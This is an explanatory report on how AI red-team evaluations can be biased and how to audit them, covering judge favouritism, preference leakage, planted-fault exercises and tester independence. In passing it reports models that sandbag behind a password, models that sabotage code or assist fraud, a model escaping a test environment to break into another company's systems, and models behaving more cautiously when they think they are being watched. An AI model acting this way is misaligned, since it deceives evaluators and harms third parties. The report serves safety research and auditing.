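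Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favour other models from their own family, using judges that never graded their own answers. Across four families of openly available models, a family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. The researchers explain that favouritism has to be measured by comparing different judges of the same answers, because comparing how one judge treats different families confuses favouritism with quality. For example, the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral on its own, but the other judges gave them only 42.1% because the answers were weaker than the competition.

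Safety grading is closer to the pass/fail checklists studied in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Favouritism was much weaker there than in head-to-head comparisons, but it persisted even for criteria a computer could check, such as whether a text contained commas. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe something bad were more vulnerable than those that describe something good. This is a problem for red teams, because criteria such as "contains usable instructions for a weapon" describe something bad.

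Some apparent favouritism may be confusion. A model that misread a programming problem when it wrote the code will probably misread it again when it judges the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that judges' uncertainty inflates reported self-preference, and proposes comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with those on matched answers from other models. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and the judge's quality, and still found favouritism. The cause matters less to a safety team than the result, because a confused judge also passes harmful answers from its own family.

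### Preference leakage

A judge can also inflate the scores of a model from a different family if that model was trained on data from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues, whose experiment with student models came up earlier, call this preference leakage.

The judge favoured a student model more when it was more closely related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The favouritism score averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged the student, and about 20% when the data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the writer and judge were closely related, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% for more distant versions.

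The kind of training also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the related model only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices. A safety team might therefore do less damage by having a model compare refusals than by having it write them.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest is not a reliable check. In 82% of cases, a small classifier trained for the purpose could identify which of three students had written an answer. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the favouritism between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests the judges were responding partly to tone and rhythm.

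### Evidence that the effect is small

Several studies have looked for these biases and not found them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for two small models that coach dental hygiene students. Five judges then graded the results. None met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own family, and the Claude judge did not consistently favour models trained on more of Claude's data. But the smallest training set contained 1,000 of Claude's examples. If those were enough to give both models Claude's style, adding more would have made little difference, and the test would have missed any preference for it.

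Two safety tests found no clear sign that AI judges grade their own company's models differently. *AURA-Eval* (2026) graded AI agents with three AI judges, then replaced whichever judge came from the same company as the agent. The share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which could be chance. *JailNewsBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fake news, found no significant difference between models judging themselves and models judging each other.

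*MHSafeEval* (2026) is less convincing. It found that a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed about harmful advice from AI counsellors roughly as often when the counsellor was GPT (60%) as when it was Gemini (62%). Agreement can't show which judge was more lenient, for the same reason that kappa couldn't in the example of the 200 transcripts.

The best evidence on safety grading comes from *CAREBench*, which has 7,489 verdicts from individual judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how badly each model behaved, *CAREBench* found that the odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. If an unrelated judge would fail 30% of a model's answers, a related one would fail about 23%. The ranking of the models did not change, because their failure rates were so widely spread, from 2.3% to 58%.

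These results can be reconciled because *AURA-Eval* replaced one judge in three, and one vote often doesn't change a panel's verdict. A bias that is clear in thousands of individual verdicts can therefore disappear in a panel's totals. Such a bias is unlikely to make a dangerous model look like the safest one on the market, but it could easily change the result when a developer compares two versions of its own chatbot that differ by a few points, or checks a failure rate against a fixed limit for release.

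### Choosing who judges the result

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another model family. *CoEval* (2026) removes any judge that shares a vendor with the model under test, so a model can't benefit from its own family's vote. The correction made no difference to the results in that study, but it takes little effort. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) also excludes the family that wrote the training data, which guards against preference leakage. Its judges graded answers against the source article, because grading them against the training model's answer would have rewarded imitation.

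Using judges from several model families also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges reduced favouritism without eliminating it. But models from different companies may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. In the invented loop, the measured failure rate would still be 1% if polite openings also fooled the outside judge.

Changing the family also doesn't help when a chatbot has learned to score well with one particular judge. The developer then needs a judge that has never supplied a training signal. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to train models that rank texts and a separate one to test them. The separate judge rated a large model trained directly on the first judge's labels below a smaller model that had learned from the large one. According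 to the paper, the large model had picked up the first judge's quirks along with its good judgement. If the same judge had been used for both training and testing, the developer might well have chosen the wrong model.

The developer can easily lose this separation by repeatedly rewriting the training judge's instructions until its verdicts match the separate judge's, because both judges then shape the chatbot. The developer can still use the separate judge sparingly to choose between finished models.

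People can catch harmful answers that all the models miss, provided they read answers the judge passed. Many teams ask a person to review the answers the judge flagged. In the loop example, that person would read ten answers and find all ten harmful, so the judge would look excellent despite having missed 70 harmful answers among the 990 it passed. A person who reads 100 of those 990 at random will find about seven harmful ones, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 1,000. Reading 100 answers at six minutes each takes ten hours.

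Human checks are less likely to catch rare failures. If one in 1,000 passed answers is harmful, a person who reads 100 of them has about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. The value of a check also depends on who reads the answers. *CAREBench* chose the weights for its three judges by comparing their verdicts with parents' verdicts, and the resulting panel agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other (kappa of 0.55 and 0.52). Agreement with parents is a sensible standard for advice to teenagers, where a parent's opinion is relevant, but it would mean little for instructions on growing a virus.

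Claude Opus 4.6 received 70% of the panel's weight based on the same comparison with parents, although it was also one of the models under test and had one of the lowest failure rates. *CAREBench* recalculated the results without it as a judge, and the model still did relatively well. Any developer whose best judge is related to its own model should publish the same calculation.

Mara's team of three can use all of these remedies. One model judges the answers during training, and a second model, from an unrelated family and not used in training, produces the score for release. Tom then reads 100 random answers that the second model passed. If the reported failure rate is 1% and he finds seven harmful answers, the best estimate of the true rate is about 8%, with a plausible range from 4% to 15%. The team should give that estimate to whoever decides on release.

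## Testing whether an evaluation favours known attack styles

Fair grading gives an accurate failure rate for the attacks a team tried, but not for attacks the team never thought of. A team can check its own evaluation for bias towards familiar attack styles in several ways.

| Test | What the team needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed authors | Attacks from two teams, only one of which supplies training data | Training helps much more against that team's attacks |
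| Left-out style | Attacks sorted by style, and an extra training run for each style withheld | The chatbot still fails often on the withheld style |
| Overlap of findings | Two teams' separate lists of the failures they found | Each team found many failures that the other missed |
| Planted failures | Somebody outside the team to train faults into copies of the chatbot | The team finds mostly faults in familiar styles |
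| Field comparison | Reports from users and outside testers after release | Most reported failures use styles missing from the golden set |

### Crossed authors

Teams A and B each write 400 attacks for a test. The developer trains the chatbot on other attacks by team A and on none by team B, then runs all 800 test attacks on the old and new versions. In this invented example, the failure rates are:

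| | Team A's attacks | Team B's attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| After training | 3% | 12% | 9 points |

The gap has grown by 8 points. If the developer had tested only the new version, it couldn't have told whether team B's attacks were unfamiliar to the chatbot or just harder. The old version failed about equally often on both sets, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

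When the starting rates are far apart, the team should also compare percentage reductions. If failures fell from 10% to 1% on team A's attacks and from 40% to 4% on team B's, the gap between the two rates would shrink by 27 points even though training removed 90% of the failures in both sets. In the main example, training removed 90% of the failures on team A's attacks and 61% on team B's.

If all 1,600 results were independent, the margin of error for the 8-point growth would be:

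1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.31 × 0.69/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/400) = 7.3 points

Both versions face the same attacks, so their results aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.3 points, but using the same attacks usually narrows the interval. If every attack that beats the new version also beat the old one, the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points.

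The interval widens again when one person writes many of the attacks. That person's prompts tend to use the same tricks and wording, so training is likely to fix many of them together or none of them. Suppose eight people on each team wrote 50 attacks each, and the changes in results for any two attacks by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or 1.86, and the interval runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the team can no longer rule out that the gap grew by chance. The same number of attacks would be much better evidence if 40 people on each team had written ten each, because the factor would be only 1.2 and the interval would run from 1 to 15 points.

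A team that doesn't know the correlation can use a cluster bootstrap. Each round draws authors at random, allowing repeats and keeping each author's attacks together, and recalculates the growth in the gap. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of whether published AI hacking results can be reproduced, planned at least 2,000 such rounds, drawing whole papers instead of authors. With only eight authors on each team, the interval tends to be too narrow.

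None of this accounts for random variation in training. Geva and colleagues, who also tested a model on text by unfamiliar authors, repeated some of their comparisons nine times because the results varied so much.

The two teams also need the same instructions, hours and tools because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these can change what red teamers find, as can the make-up of the team. If the developer can afford a second training run, it should train another copy on team B's attacks only. If team A's attacks then become the harder set, familiarity is the likely cause.

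A small gap is weak reassurance, because team B may know many of team A's styles. Even with the 12% failure rate in the example, training could have done almost nothing against new styles. If two thirds of team B's attacks use styles that team A knows, and the chatbot fails on 3% of those, it must fail on 30% of the rest to reach 12% overall.

### Leaving one style out

A team without a second set of authors can withhold one of its own styles from training. Suppose it knows four styles. The developer trains one version of the chatbot on all four, and four more versions that each miss one style. These figures are also invented:

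| Style | Failure before training | Failure when trained on it | Failure when withheld | Improvement that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional frame | 35% | 2% | 9% | 79% |
| Encoded text | 20% | 1% | 16% | 21% |
| Several messages | 40% | 5% | 34% | 17% |
| Switching languages | 15% | 2% | 4% | 85% |

The last column divides the improvement without training on the style by the improvement with it. For encoded text, that is 4 points divided by 19. Training on other styles therefore helped the chatbot a lot with fictional frames but very little with encoded text.

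If the developer can do only one of these extra runs, it can compare failures on the withheld style with failures on the styles it kept. For example, failures on attacks spread over several messages might fall from 40% to 34%, while the average for the other three styles falls from 23% to 2%. This takes fewer runs, but the result is less clear because some styles are harder to train against than others.

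The results also give a rough value for f_u, the failure rate on unknown styles in the earlier bias formula. The average failure rate is 15.75% for withheld styles and 2.5% for trained ones. If 95% of the golden set and 60% of real attacks use known styles, the reported rate is too low by 0.35 × 13.25, or about 4.6 percentage points.

That is probably an underestimate. The team has heard of the styles it withholds, while a truly unknown style may have less in common with the training data. The chatbot may also have seen a well-known trick such as Base64 in earlier training, in which case the trick hasn't really been withheld. Mixed attacks cause the same problem, because a novelist's request written in Base64 belongs to two styles and the developer has to remove it when withholding either one.

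With 200 test attacks per style, the margin of error for a rate of 16% is about 5 percentage points, so the team can detect the large differences in the table but not small ones.

### Overlap of findings

Two teams can also estimate how many kinds of failure they have both missed. Suppose team A finds 40 distinct kinds, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If its 30 kinds are also 30% of all that exist, there are 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, which leaves 42 unseen.

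Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The general formula is:

estimated total = A's findings × B's findings ÷ findings in common

If the teams had 24 findings in common, the same formula would give 1,200 ÷ 24, or 50. The teams would have found 46 of those 50, so their search would look nearly complete.

The estimate assumes that a failure on team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on team B's. This assumption doesn't hold if the teams learned from the same papers. It also doesn't hold if some failures are easier to find than others, even when the teams have never had any contact. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 easy and 60 hard. Team A finds 36 easy and 4 hard ones, while team B finds 27 easy and 3 hard ones. If the teams worked independently, their lists would have about 24 failures in common, so the formula would give a total of about 50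 instead of 100.

Greater overlap also makes the estimate look more precise. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives 97 for the first case, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129. For 24 in common, it gives 50, with an interval of about 46 to 55, so the team would be more confident in the worse estimate.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If team A tests biology while team B tests fraud, few findings will match and the estimate will be far too high. Matches can also be missed when the teams describe the same failure in different words. Missing three of the 12 matches raises the estimate from 100 to 133. Both teams should search the same area, and someone from neither team should match the lists.

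Software inspectors have tried capture-recapture for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 design reviews but did not know the true number of defects. Later researchers found that it tends to underestimate the total. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Two red teams should therefore treat their estimate as a rough minimum.

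With more teams, evaluators can use methods that account for some failures being easier to find than others. Most of the studies reviewed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recommend such a method.

Adding a different kind of source may help more than adding another similar team. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. It used two logs of the agents' messages and a record of their environment's final state, which showed what they had changed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three sources, but in only 10 with the message logs alone. For a red team, user complaints could serve as the third source.

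Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before.

### Planted failures

To measure what share of failures a team finds, someone outside the team can train known faults into copies of the chatbot. For example, one copy might write phishing emails whenever the user switches languages mid-sentence. That person should include faults triggered by both familiar and unfamiliar attack styles, leave some copies without planted faults, and give the team its usual time and tools.

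Suppose the team finds 9 of 10 planted faults in familiar styles but only 3 of 10 in unfamiliar ones. If the team were equally good at finding both, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2 times in 100. The team's overall detection rate, 12 out of 20 or 60%, also gives a crude estimate of the number of real failures. If the team has found 30 real failures, there are about 50 in total. This estimate works only if the real failures are as hard to find as the planted ones.

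Whoever plants the faults has to work separately from the team that looks for them, since a team that plants its own faults will plant the kind it knows how to find. Using the team's past findings as the list of faults to find is worse. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a vendor's test of tools that look for security flaws in code, the vendor's own scanner scores 100% in every category because its findings define the reference set.

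The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners separated these roles in an exercise on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of three or four people prepared five models, and a second team of similar size had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models would do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

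After 160 hours, the searchers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which can bring out a hidden ability. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score as accusing every model. If the test had included no honest models, finding both sandbaggers would have looked like a complete success.

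The searchers had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, so the result depends heavily on how hard the planters try. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one searching team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Planted faults may also be harder or easier to find than accidental ones.

Researchers can repeat such exercises many times by using AI investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

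The researchers also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that had run a standard list of scenarios on each model. The agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it did better on some behaviours and worse on others. It spotted models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, while its success with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage. After reading the Petri material, the agent asked the models about a third as many questions, and in half of these attempts it used them to test ideas taken from Petri. A human red team that starts by reading an existing test set might narrow its search in the same way.

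The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%. A team that plants every fault in the same way may therefore get a misleading result.

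AuditBench has some role overlap of its own. In one case, the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. But the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop those tools, so the tools may do less well on faults that their makers haven't seen.

Researchers can also test an evaluation program on models with planted faults. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that their program reliably distinguished ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This test is a useful minimum, but a program that passes it could still miss subtler faults.

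### Field comparison

After release, a team can compare its test with reports of failures from users and from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Someone sorts the reports by attack style and checks which styles were in the golden set.

Suppose a developer learns of 54 successful attacks, six in known styles and 48 in others. Known styles account for only 11% of these successes but a larger share of attempts, because the chatbot resists them better. If it fails on 2% of attacks in known styles and 24% of the rest, as in the earlier example, each reported success in a known style represents 12 times as many attempts as one in another style. The ratio of attempts in known styles to attempts in other styles is therefore 6 × 12 to 48, or 72 to 48, so about 60% of real attacks use known styles. This gives a rough value for w, which no developer can measure before release.

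The calculation assumes that people report both kinds equally often, which is probably wrong, since bounty hunters look for new tricks and a criminal who gets a working phishing email won't report it. Some of the styles may also have appeared after the team wrote its test. Failing to predict those styles is a reason to update the test, but it isn't evidence that the team overlooked something it should have known.

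Developers should keep duplicate reports because they show how common a failure is. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that an ordinary bug report doesn't show how many users encountered the bug. The paper estimates the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 20 failures each appear once among 400 reports, the chance is about 5%. The method was accurate on simulated bugs, but it assumes that the reports are a fair sample of what users encounter.

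The team can also calculate what share of all known failures it caught before release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites a software product for which inspection caught 82%. The share may be high because the inspectors were thorough, or because few people used the product and reported its faults.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

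In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had designed several of the tests around its own models or policies.

| OpenAI's test | How OpenAI built it | Result for the Claude models |
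|---|---|---|
| Instructions that conflict with a user's requests | Human red teamers found the conversations by attacking OpenAI's models | Slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 questions in areas that OpenAI's policies prohibit, with about 20 variations each | Slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Short factual questions without web access | The questions were meant to be hard for ChatGPT | Many more refusals, but a similar ratio of right to wrong answers to o3's |
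| Scheming, such as lying about a task | Nearly all 13 scenarios came from work against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Almost no difference between the companies |

OpenAI warned that these were not like-for-like comparisons. It had expected Claude to do well on the test of conflicting instructions because the conversations targeted OpenAI's own models. It noted that Claude might have other weaknesses that the test didn't cover. It also said the origin of the scheming scenarios made direct comparisons difficult.

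OpenAI's results can't show how much its tests helped or hurt its own models. The similar scheming rates might mean that the test was fair, or that a bias against OpenAI's models hid a real difference.

The exchange did expose a bias in the grading. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked an answer as a failure when the model redirected a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on the jailbreak test to them.

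The companies' models also had different weaknesses in another test, where they had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. Appeals to authority or sympathy often worked on o3, but Sonnet 4 resisted them. Sonnet 4 often gave in to claims that the rules had changed, which o3 resisted. A golden set built from o3's failures would have missed some of Sonnet 4's.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had found room for improvement in areas OpenAI was already working on, including excessive flattery and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also tested less familiar subjects, such as whistleblowing. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every idea for an evaluation.

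A future exchange could measure how much better models do on their own developer's tests. Suppose both companies test the same behaviour and score it the same way, and that OpenAI's model fails on 4% of OpenAI's test and 10% of Anthropic's, while Claude fails on 9% of OpenAI's and 5% of Anthropic's. The average failure rate is 4.5% on the developer's own test and 9.5% on the other company's, a difference of 5 percentage points. Since both models take both tests, this difference can't be due to one test being harder or one model being safer overall. The 2025 tests covered different behaviours, so their results can't be used for this calculation.

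In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to a second exchange. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the article, they had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's released models and promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites second-hand coverage that they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests that a company might fear helping a competitor or creating written evidence of a known risk, but he has no evidence that either concern ended the talks.

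Researchers also test several companies' models without a reciprocal testing agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes models from different developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic and one works at the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the testing was not reciprocal, the results can't show whether differences between the models are real or come from a developer testing its own models.

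## Checking a developer's claim of independence from outside

When a developer writes that an "independent red team" tested its chatbot, the testers may work for a government institute, a company the developer hired or another of the developer's own departments. An auditor, regulator or customer can find out what the phrase means by asking six questions, in this order:

1. Who wrote the attacks, who rated the answers and who supplied the training data? The developer should have a list of every person, supplier and AI model that did each job. If the same name appears under attacks and training data, the reported failure rate may be far too low.
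2. Who do these people report to? An organisation chart and the testing contract should show who approves the test plan and who can end the work. A red team has little protection if its head reports to the manager responsible for the launch date.
3. Who could see the test items? The access log answers this for the developer's staff. If the test ran on the developer's servers, the contract should also say whether the developer may keep the prompts, unless the two sides encrypted them as in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot.
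4. Who pays the testers, and for what else? The contract gives the fee. A signed disclosure should list other business with the developer, investments, recent jobs and job offers.
5. Who decides what the testers may publish? The contract should say what the developer can remove from a report, on what grounds, and how long it can delay publication.
6. What happened to unwelcome findings? A dated register should record each finding and what the developer did about it. If the register contains nothing unwelcome, it is worth asking the testers whether any finding disappeared between their first draft and the final report.

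Good answers to the last five questions can't make up for a bad answer to the first, even if the tester has a secure budget and is free to publish.

Customers seldom get to read a developer's contracts with its testers, but they can ask the developer for written answers and ask the testers to confirm them. Some testers publish their terms. Under UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, for example, assessors set the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they review a system's outputs. The applicant can correct facts but has no control over the ratings. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a developer should disclose, including how it ran each test and how the results affected its decisions.

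### The questions applied to GPT-6 Astra

Readers of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, and of the outside tests described earlier, can answer some of the questions.

| Question | What is public | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote, rated and trained? | GPT-Red wrote prompt injections for both training and testing. Gray Swan used attacks from its own competitions. | The judge used in each test, and whether it also guided training |
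| Who reports to whom? | OpenAI ran many of the tests itself. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute are separate organisations. | Whether OpenAI's testers answer to the person responsible for the launch |
| Who could see the items? | OpenAI kept the attackers for one jailbreak test out of training, and built two alignment tests after training had ended. | The access logs, and whether any of Gray Swan's competition attacks had reached the training data |
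| Who pays? | The British government funds the institute. | Gray Swan's fee and its other business with OpenAI |
| Who may publish? | Unfavourable results from both outside testers are public. | The publication clauses |
| What happened to unwelcome findings? | The institute saw malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs of one test. | What OpenAI changed as a result |

The answers vary from test to test, so a customer should ask the questions about each figure separately. Gray Swan's test, for example, does better on the first question than OpenAI's test with GPT-Red.

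### Why an outside tester may not be independent

The developer usually chooses the outside tester and decides what it may examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. Refusing the developer's money doesn't solve this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's agreement to get access, so the company still sets the terms. Testers who hope to examine the developer's next model therefore have a reason to criticize the current one less harshly.

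Outsiders may also do only part of an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing test items from deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. A developer could likewise invite outsiders to write attacks, then rate the model's answers under its own rules.

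Some outside testers, like the suppliers discussed earlier, also sell training data to the developers they test. Others have no such ties but learned to attack models from the same public datasets as the developer's red team, so they lack the kind of independence that matters most for finding unfamiliar attacks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay outside testers comes from audits of factory pollution. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

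The researchers randomly selected some factories for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and wrongly cleared far fewer factories. The better reports also led factories in the new system to cut their pollution.

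Because the factories that joined the new system were chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the system caused these improvements. It can't show which part of the system was responsible, since the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together.

An invented example shows why random assignment and re-checks may depend on each other. A company that tests chatbots hopes for a $500,000 contract next year. If the developer chooses its tester, the company has a 90% chance of getting the contract after a lenient report and a 60% chance after an honest one. If a regulator assigns testers at random, the chance is 75% either way. The regulator may also re-check one report in five. A re-check always exposes a lenient report, and the company then loses the contract.

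| Arrangement | Expected fee next year after an honest report | After a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Developer chooses, with re-checks | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Random assignment | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Random assignment, with re-checks | $375,000 | $300,000 |

Re-checks alone reduce the reward for leniency without removing it, while random assignment alone removes it but gives the company no reason to be careful. With both, an honest report is worth $75,000 more to the company than a lenient one. If the regulator re-checked half the reports, re-checks alone would be enough, because a lenient report would be worth only $225,000 even if the developer chose its evaluator. In every case, the company gets this year's fee whatever it reports, so the pressure comes from next year's contract, and banning payment for good results wouldn't remove it.

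Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would copy Gujarat's central payment. But if each company could choose its own tester, the tester would still have a reason to please it.

Re-checks would also do less for AI than for pollution, because rereading a chatbot's answers can't reveal attacks that nobody tried.

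### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but gets access to a developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

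In September, the heads of both companies promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting evaluators publish their findings. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

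Even under such terms, a developer can remove a lot of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of what supports its conclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions.

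OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Its September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could use the same day. A customer should still ask how long the delay can last, and whether the report will describe the model as the assessors found it or only after the fixes.

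The pilots are fairly small. Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they don't have employee-level access.

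Most of these terms concern ties between evaluator and developer, and don't require the developer to separate attacking, rating and training. But an embedded evaluator is well placed to notice when the same people or models do all three. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Apollo Research will examine both training and tests. With enough access from OpenAI, either group could check whether the test items resemble the training data.

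Working in the developer's offices also creates ties to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise their new friends. An embedded evaluator using a staff account might also see a slightly safer model than customers do. Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average.

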